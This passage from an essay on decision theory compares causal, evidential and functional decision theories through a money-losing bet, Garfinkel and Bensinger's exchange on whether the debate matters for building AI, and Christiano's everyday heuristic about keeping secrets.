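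But holding it fixed can cost her money. The post cites Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who describe a CDT agent accepting a bet that loses money on average. In a case of this kind, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer can always find one that she thinks is at least 50 percent likely to be full. By CDT's formula, that box is worth at least $1.50, so she buys it. But the box she buys is full only when the seller was wrong, so on average it is worth 75 cents and she loses 25 cents.

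The buyer has no earlier plan to honor here, so a causal decision theorist can't say that the critic is judging a disposition when she should be judging an act. But an EDT agent would also refuse to buy, so the case bears on the dispute between causal and evidential theories, which Christiano never called semantic, and gives no reason to be updateless.

### What to build

Garfinkel leans toward CDT, but he doesn't think anyone should build AI systems that always do what CDT recommends. He argues that it will rarely be rational to build a system that takes both of Newcomb's boxes, whichever theory is correct, so people who work on AI safety can mostly ignore the philosophers' debate. In *Realism and Rationality*, he puts the chance that normative decision theory will ultimately help avoid large-scale accidents with AI at less than 10 percent. He argues that someone can know what an agent should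 do without knowing which designs lead to disaster. He is somewhat more hopeful about research that compares how algorithms perform.

Bensinger replied that MIRI had never been trying to pick a theory to install in a machine. Its researchers took the strange behavior that CDT and EDT recommend as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, and they hoped that clearing up the confusion would help them understand how optimization works, in brains as well as in computers. Garfinkel thought normative claims would probably not help much with this, just as learning that utilitarianism is true would reveal little about how minds make decisions. His doubt is reasonable if decision theory is about an irreducible "should." It is weaker if decision theory resembles probability theory, as Bensinger thinks it may, because probability theory is useful both for guiding reasoning and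 for explaining it.

Bensinger also thought that technology could make the disagreement practical. If someone learned to emulate whole brains tomorrow, causal decision theorists could face prisoner's dilemmas against their own copies, and CDT would prescribe defecting. Those who saw this coming could commit to cooperating before anyone copied them, as CDT prescribes. But CDT and FDT would prescribe different acts for everyone who had made no such commitment.

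The two criteria also don't always agree about what to build. Garfinkel's maker of twin AI systems should have them cooperate under either criterion, because she writes both programs. Suppose instead that two engineers who reason exactly alike each build one system, and that the systems will play the same prisoner's dilemma without being able to inspect each other. Neither engineer can affect what the other builds, so by R_CDT each should build a system that defects, and each system gets 1. By R_FDT each should build one that cooperates, and each system gets 2. Garfinkel suspected that the criteria might diverge over cooperation without causal contact.

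Such cases may be rare outside thought experiments. The abstract of *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that causal and evidential rules rarely disagree in realistic cases, and that one can often handle the exceptions by changing other parts of the problem's description. Christiano finds more use for the unusual theories in everyday life. As a first approximation, he suggests considering both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that one would make it. Someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told her this one if she were known to reveal secrets. A causal decision theorist who wants people to keep confiding in her will usually keep the secret too. The two approaches would disagree if the friend who told her had died and nobody else would ever learn that she had revealed it.
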